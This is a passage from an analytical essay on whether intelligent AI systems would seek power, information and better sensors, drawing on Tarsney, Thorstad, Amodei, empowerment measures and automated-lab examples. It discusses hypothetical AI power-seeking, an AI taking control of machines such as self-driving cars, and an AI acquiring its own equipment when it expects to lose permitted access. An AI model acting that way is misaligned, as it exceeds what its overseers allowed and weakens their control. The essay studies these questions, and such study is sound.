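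Much of the disagreement comes from what each philosopher assumes an agent can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, while Gallow's may also care about how they reach them, so some of Gallow's agents would rather not know what the future holds. Tarsney recognises that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to dislike this than to like it, so agents might still seek power more often than not. The same argument could apply to seeking information.

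But Tarsney also shows that this predicts little. Information is almost never free, and most real choices close some options while opening others. He proves that no measure of power can rank all possible situations in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If three outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0, the first option has an expected value of 1 and the second 5/6. If one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0, the first has an expected value of 1/3 and the second 1/2. Similarly, a smoke alarm suits an agent that wants to avoid one disaster, while a metal detector suits one looking for a single treasure.

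Tarsney thinks predictions that an AI will seek power work best for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. That ability would help with nearly every goal. In a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources, he thinks we may learn relatively little from these predictions about what an AI will do.

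An AI that wants better sensors might still limit what it does to get them. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI could likewise request a second X-ray without trying to take control of every scanner in the country. Thorstad also criticises theorems about power-seeking for assuming almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Designers can strongly influence whether an AI seeks more data, because they can train a medical model to request a scan when it is unsure or to answer from the data it already has.

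In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei gives another reason to doubt that anyone can predict AI behaviour from first principles. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that real models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they train on, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal as the theory tends to assume. The usual argument is that an AI trained on many tasks where gaining power helps might learn to seek power in general. He thinks people wrongly treat this argument as proof.

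A similar argument about information seems more plausible, because many ordinary tasks go better if the AI looks at a file before editing it. An AI could acquire a habit of checking things without calculating what each check is worth. It might then check too much in some situations and too little in others, so the value of information would be only a rough guide to its behaviour.

### Whether intelligence makes a sensor worth more

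Suppose a weak agent faces the original even choice and reads both sensors badly. It is right 60% of the time with the poor one and 65% with the better one, so the upgrade is worth 5 to it. The upgrade is worth 15 to an agent that reads both perfectly. Intelligence can also make a sensor more valuable by letting the agent do more with the results. A precise map of a tumour is more valuable to a surgeon who can operate with the same precision.

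But intelligence can also reduce the value of a sensor. Suppose a more capable agent works out from old records that one act is 90% likely to be right. Neither yes-or-no reading is then worth anything to it. The weak agent can't make sense of the records, so the better sensor is still worth 15 to it. Both effects can occur in one clinic, where a low-risk ECG result from EchoNext is a reason to skip the ultrasound scan and a high-risk result is a reason to order one.

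An AI's interest in new sensors therefore need not grow steadily with its intelligence. It might be low while the AI can still find many new answers in existing data, and rise once the AI has found most of them.

### Measuring sensors and means of acting together

Means of acting can be valuable for two reasons. They let an agent carry out its choices and, as in the drug trial, they can reveal causes that observation leaves open. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that covers sensors and actuators (devices such as motors that act on the world) together. They called it empowerment:

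E = max I(A; S′)

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information, I, between an agent's action, A, and what its sensors register afterwards, S′, over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. It is the most information the agent could send to its own future sensors by acting.

Suppose a robot on an open floor can take one step in any of four directions or stay where it is. If its sensor shows which of the five places it has reached, its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. If walls block two of the directions, its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. If the sensor shows only whether the robot has moved, its empowerment is 1 bit with or without the walls. A robot with no working motors or no working sensors has an empowerment of zero.

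Sensor noise also reduces empowerment. If an agent can only switch a lamp on or off, and sees it through one of the yes-or-no sensors from the earlier example, its empowerment is 0.11 bits with the poor sensor and 0.37 bits with the better one.

The formula for empowerment contains no goals, so one can calculate it for an agent whose goals are unknown. This also means that a sensor's effect on empowerment can differ greatly from its value to the agent. A fixed earthquake detector adds almost nothing to an agent's empowerment, because the agent can't cause earthquakes, but a warning could save it. A panel of a thousand lamps, each with its own switch, would give an agent that could see and set them all an empowerment of 1,000 bits, even if it had no use for the light. An agent built to maximise empowerment would seek sensors and motors even if it had no other use for them, while other agents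 would seek them only as far as their goals required.

### Where more intelligence needs more data

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what would hold back an AI that was already more intelligent than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He compares intelligence with the other things a task requires. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five limiting factors:

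- Cells, animals, machines and people work at their own speeds, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Some questions lack the data to answer them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Laws, ethics and people's habits restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He isn't sure that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Such a machine would clearly help physicists who want to know which theory is true, but it could still cost more than the answer is worth to whoever pays for it.

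Better sensors can also be of little help in chaotic systems such as the weather, because even a large cut in the initial error may extend a forecast by only a few days.

Over longer periods, Amodei expects AI to get round many of these limits, partly by building tools that collect new data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things, rather than only analysing the data people give it. He guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique for measurement or intervention. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers.

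His evidence is that the same few people often make these discoveries, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. This suggests that ideas were scarce as well as data. The figures are his own guesses, though, and his company sells AI. If he is right, much of what AI contributes to biology will come through better instruments, which supports the claim about sensors. It gives less support to the claim that a capable AI would seek them, because the virtual biologist might look for new instruments only because people asked it to study a disease.

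### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Automated laboratories already do part of what Amodei describes. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues reported that a robotic system called Adam had proposed which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and run experiments to test its proposals. In 2020 a team in Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, with software choosing new ones based on earlier results. Coscientist, a 2023 system from Carnegie Mellon University built on GPT-4, planned chemical reactions and wrote the code for the machines that performed them. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that experiments designed by GPT-5 and run in Ginkgo's automated laboratory had cut the cost of producing a protein outside living cells by about 40%.

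In all four cases, people had supplied the instruments and set the goal. The systems chose what to do with the equipment, which is a limited kind of seeking. In one test, Coscientist had to identify the colours in a plate of liquid samples. It requested a reading, from a device that was already there, of how much light of each wavelength the samples absorbed. After a hint about how colours absorb light, it worked out the answer from the result.

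If an AI asked for an instrument that its laboratory doesn't have, that would be stronger evidence that a capable AI would seek better sensors. But a written request would prove little by itself, because scientific papers often end by calling for better data, and a language model can imitate them without calculating what the data would be worth. The evidence would be more convincing if the system gave up something for the instrument, such as part of a fixed budget, and stopped asking once the readings could no longer affect the result.

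### Whether models look before they choose

Language models have not always gathered information when it would help them. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested several models on games in which each button gives a reward with a different, unknown probability. A good player tries every button enough times before settling on one. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of its past results instead of the full list. In the other arrangements, the models often explored too little, although trying another button took only one turn.

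Later systems have done better on richer tasks, with near-perfect play on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The agents that learned from recordings of an expert also ran their own experiments in systems they had not encountered before. But in both cases, researchers had designed the task to allow exploration, and the agents could not succeed without exploring. Other models fail to use information they already have, like the chest X-ray models that sometimes answer without needing the image. A model that doesn't use its existing information well is unlikely to recognise when better information would be worth the effort of getting it.

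The two-act example suggests a more direct test, in which researchers could offer a model the better sensor at different prices and vary how likely each act is to be right. At even odds, the model should pay up to 34.1 for a yes-or-no reading, but when one act is already 90% likely to be right, it should pay nothing. A model that bought the reading in both situations would be seeking information whether or not it was useful, while one that bought it in neither would undervalue it at even odds. The researchers could then stop mentioning the sensor and see whether the model asked for one.

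### Other people's cameras, robots and hands

An AI can get sensor readings without owning the sensors. The powerful AI that Amodei imagines has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give instructions to people. He adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could take control of machines such as self-driving cars, and that it may not need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

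An AI can get most of the value of a better sensor by having someone else read it. Suppose a person reads the sensor for the AI but one time in ten reports the opposite of what it shows. The AI will be right 77.3% of the time, so the reports are worth 27.3 to it. Reading the sensor directly would be worth 34.1, or only 6.8 more. That difference may not justify buying a sensor for a single decision, but over a thousand similar decisions it could be worth up to 6,800. An AI that runs a thousand copies could use one sensor's readings in all of them.

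Whether this would replace a body depends on what the AI borrows. If it steers a robot while watching through the robot's camera, its movements change what it senses, so it has a body for as long as the connection lasts. Turing's proposed robot, controlled from a distance by a large computer, would have worked this way. Someone who thinks the AI needs a body could accept this arrangement and give up only the idea that the body must be its own. If the AI only receives pictures from fixed cameras, or asks a person to run a trial and report the result, it can sense or intervene without having a body.

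Delay matters more for movement than for recognition. A remotely controlled robot may drop an egg if the signal from its fingers arrives too late, but an AI can read an X-ray just as well if it arrives a second late. Some recognition also depends on quick adjustments. To judge how ripe a fruit is by squeezing it gently, for example, a distant AI would need software in the robot itself to control the grip.

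Borrowed access also depends on other people's permission. If the owner of the better sensor refuses half the time, for reasons unrelated to the decision, access is worth only about 17, and the AI would gain another 17 from having its own sensor. An AI therefore has little reason to seek its own equipment while its access is dependable, and more if it expects to lose that access. Whether it would act on that reason depends on its goals, including how much it cares about staying within its permissions.
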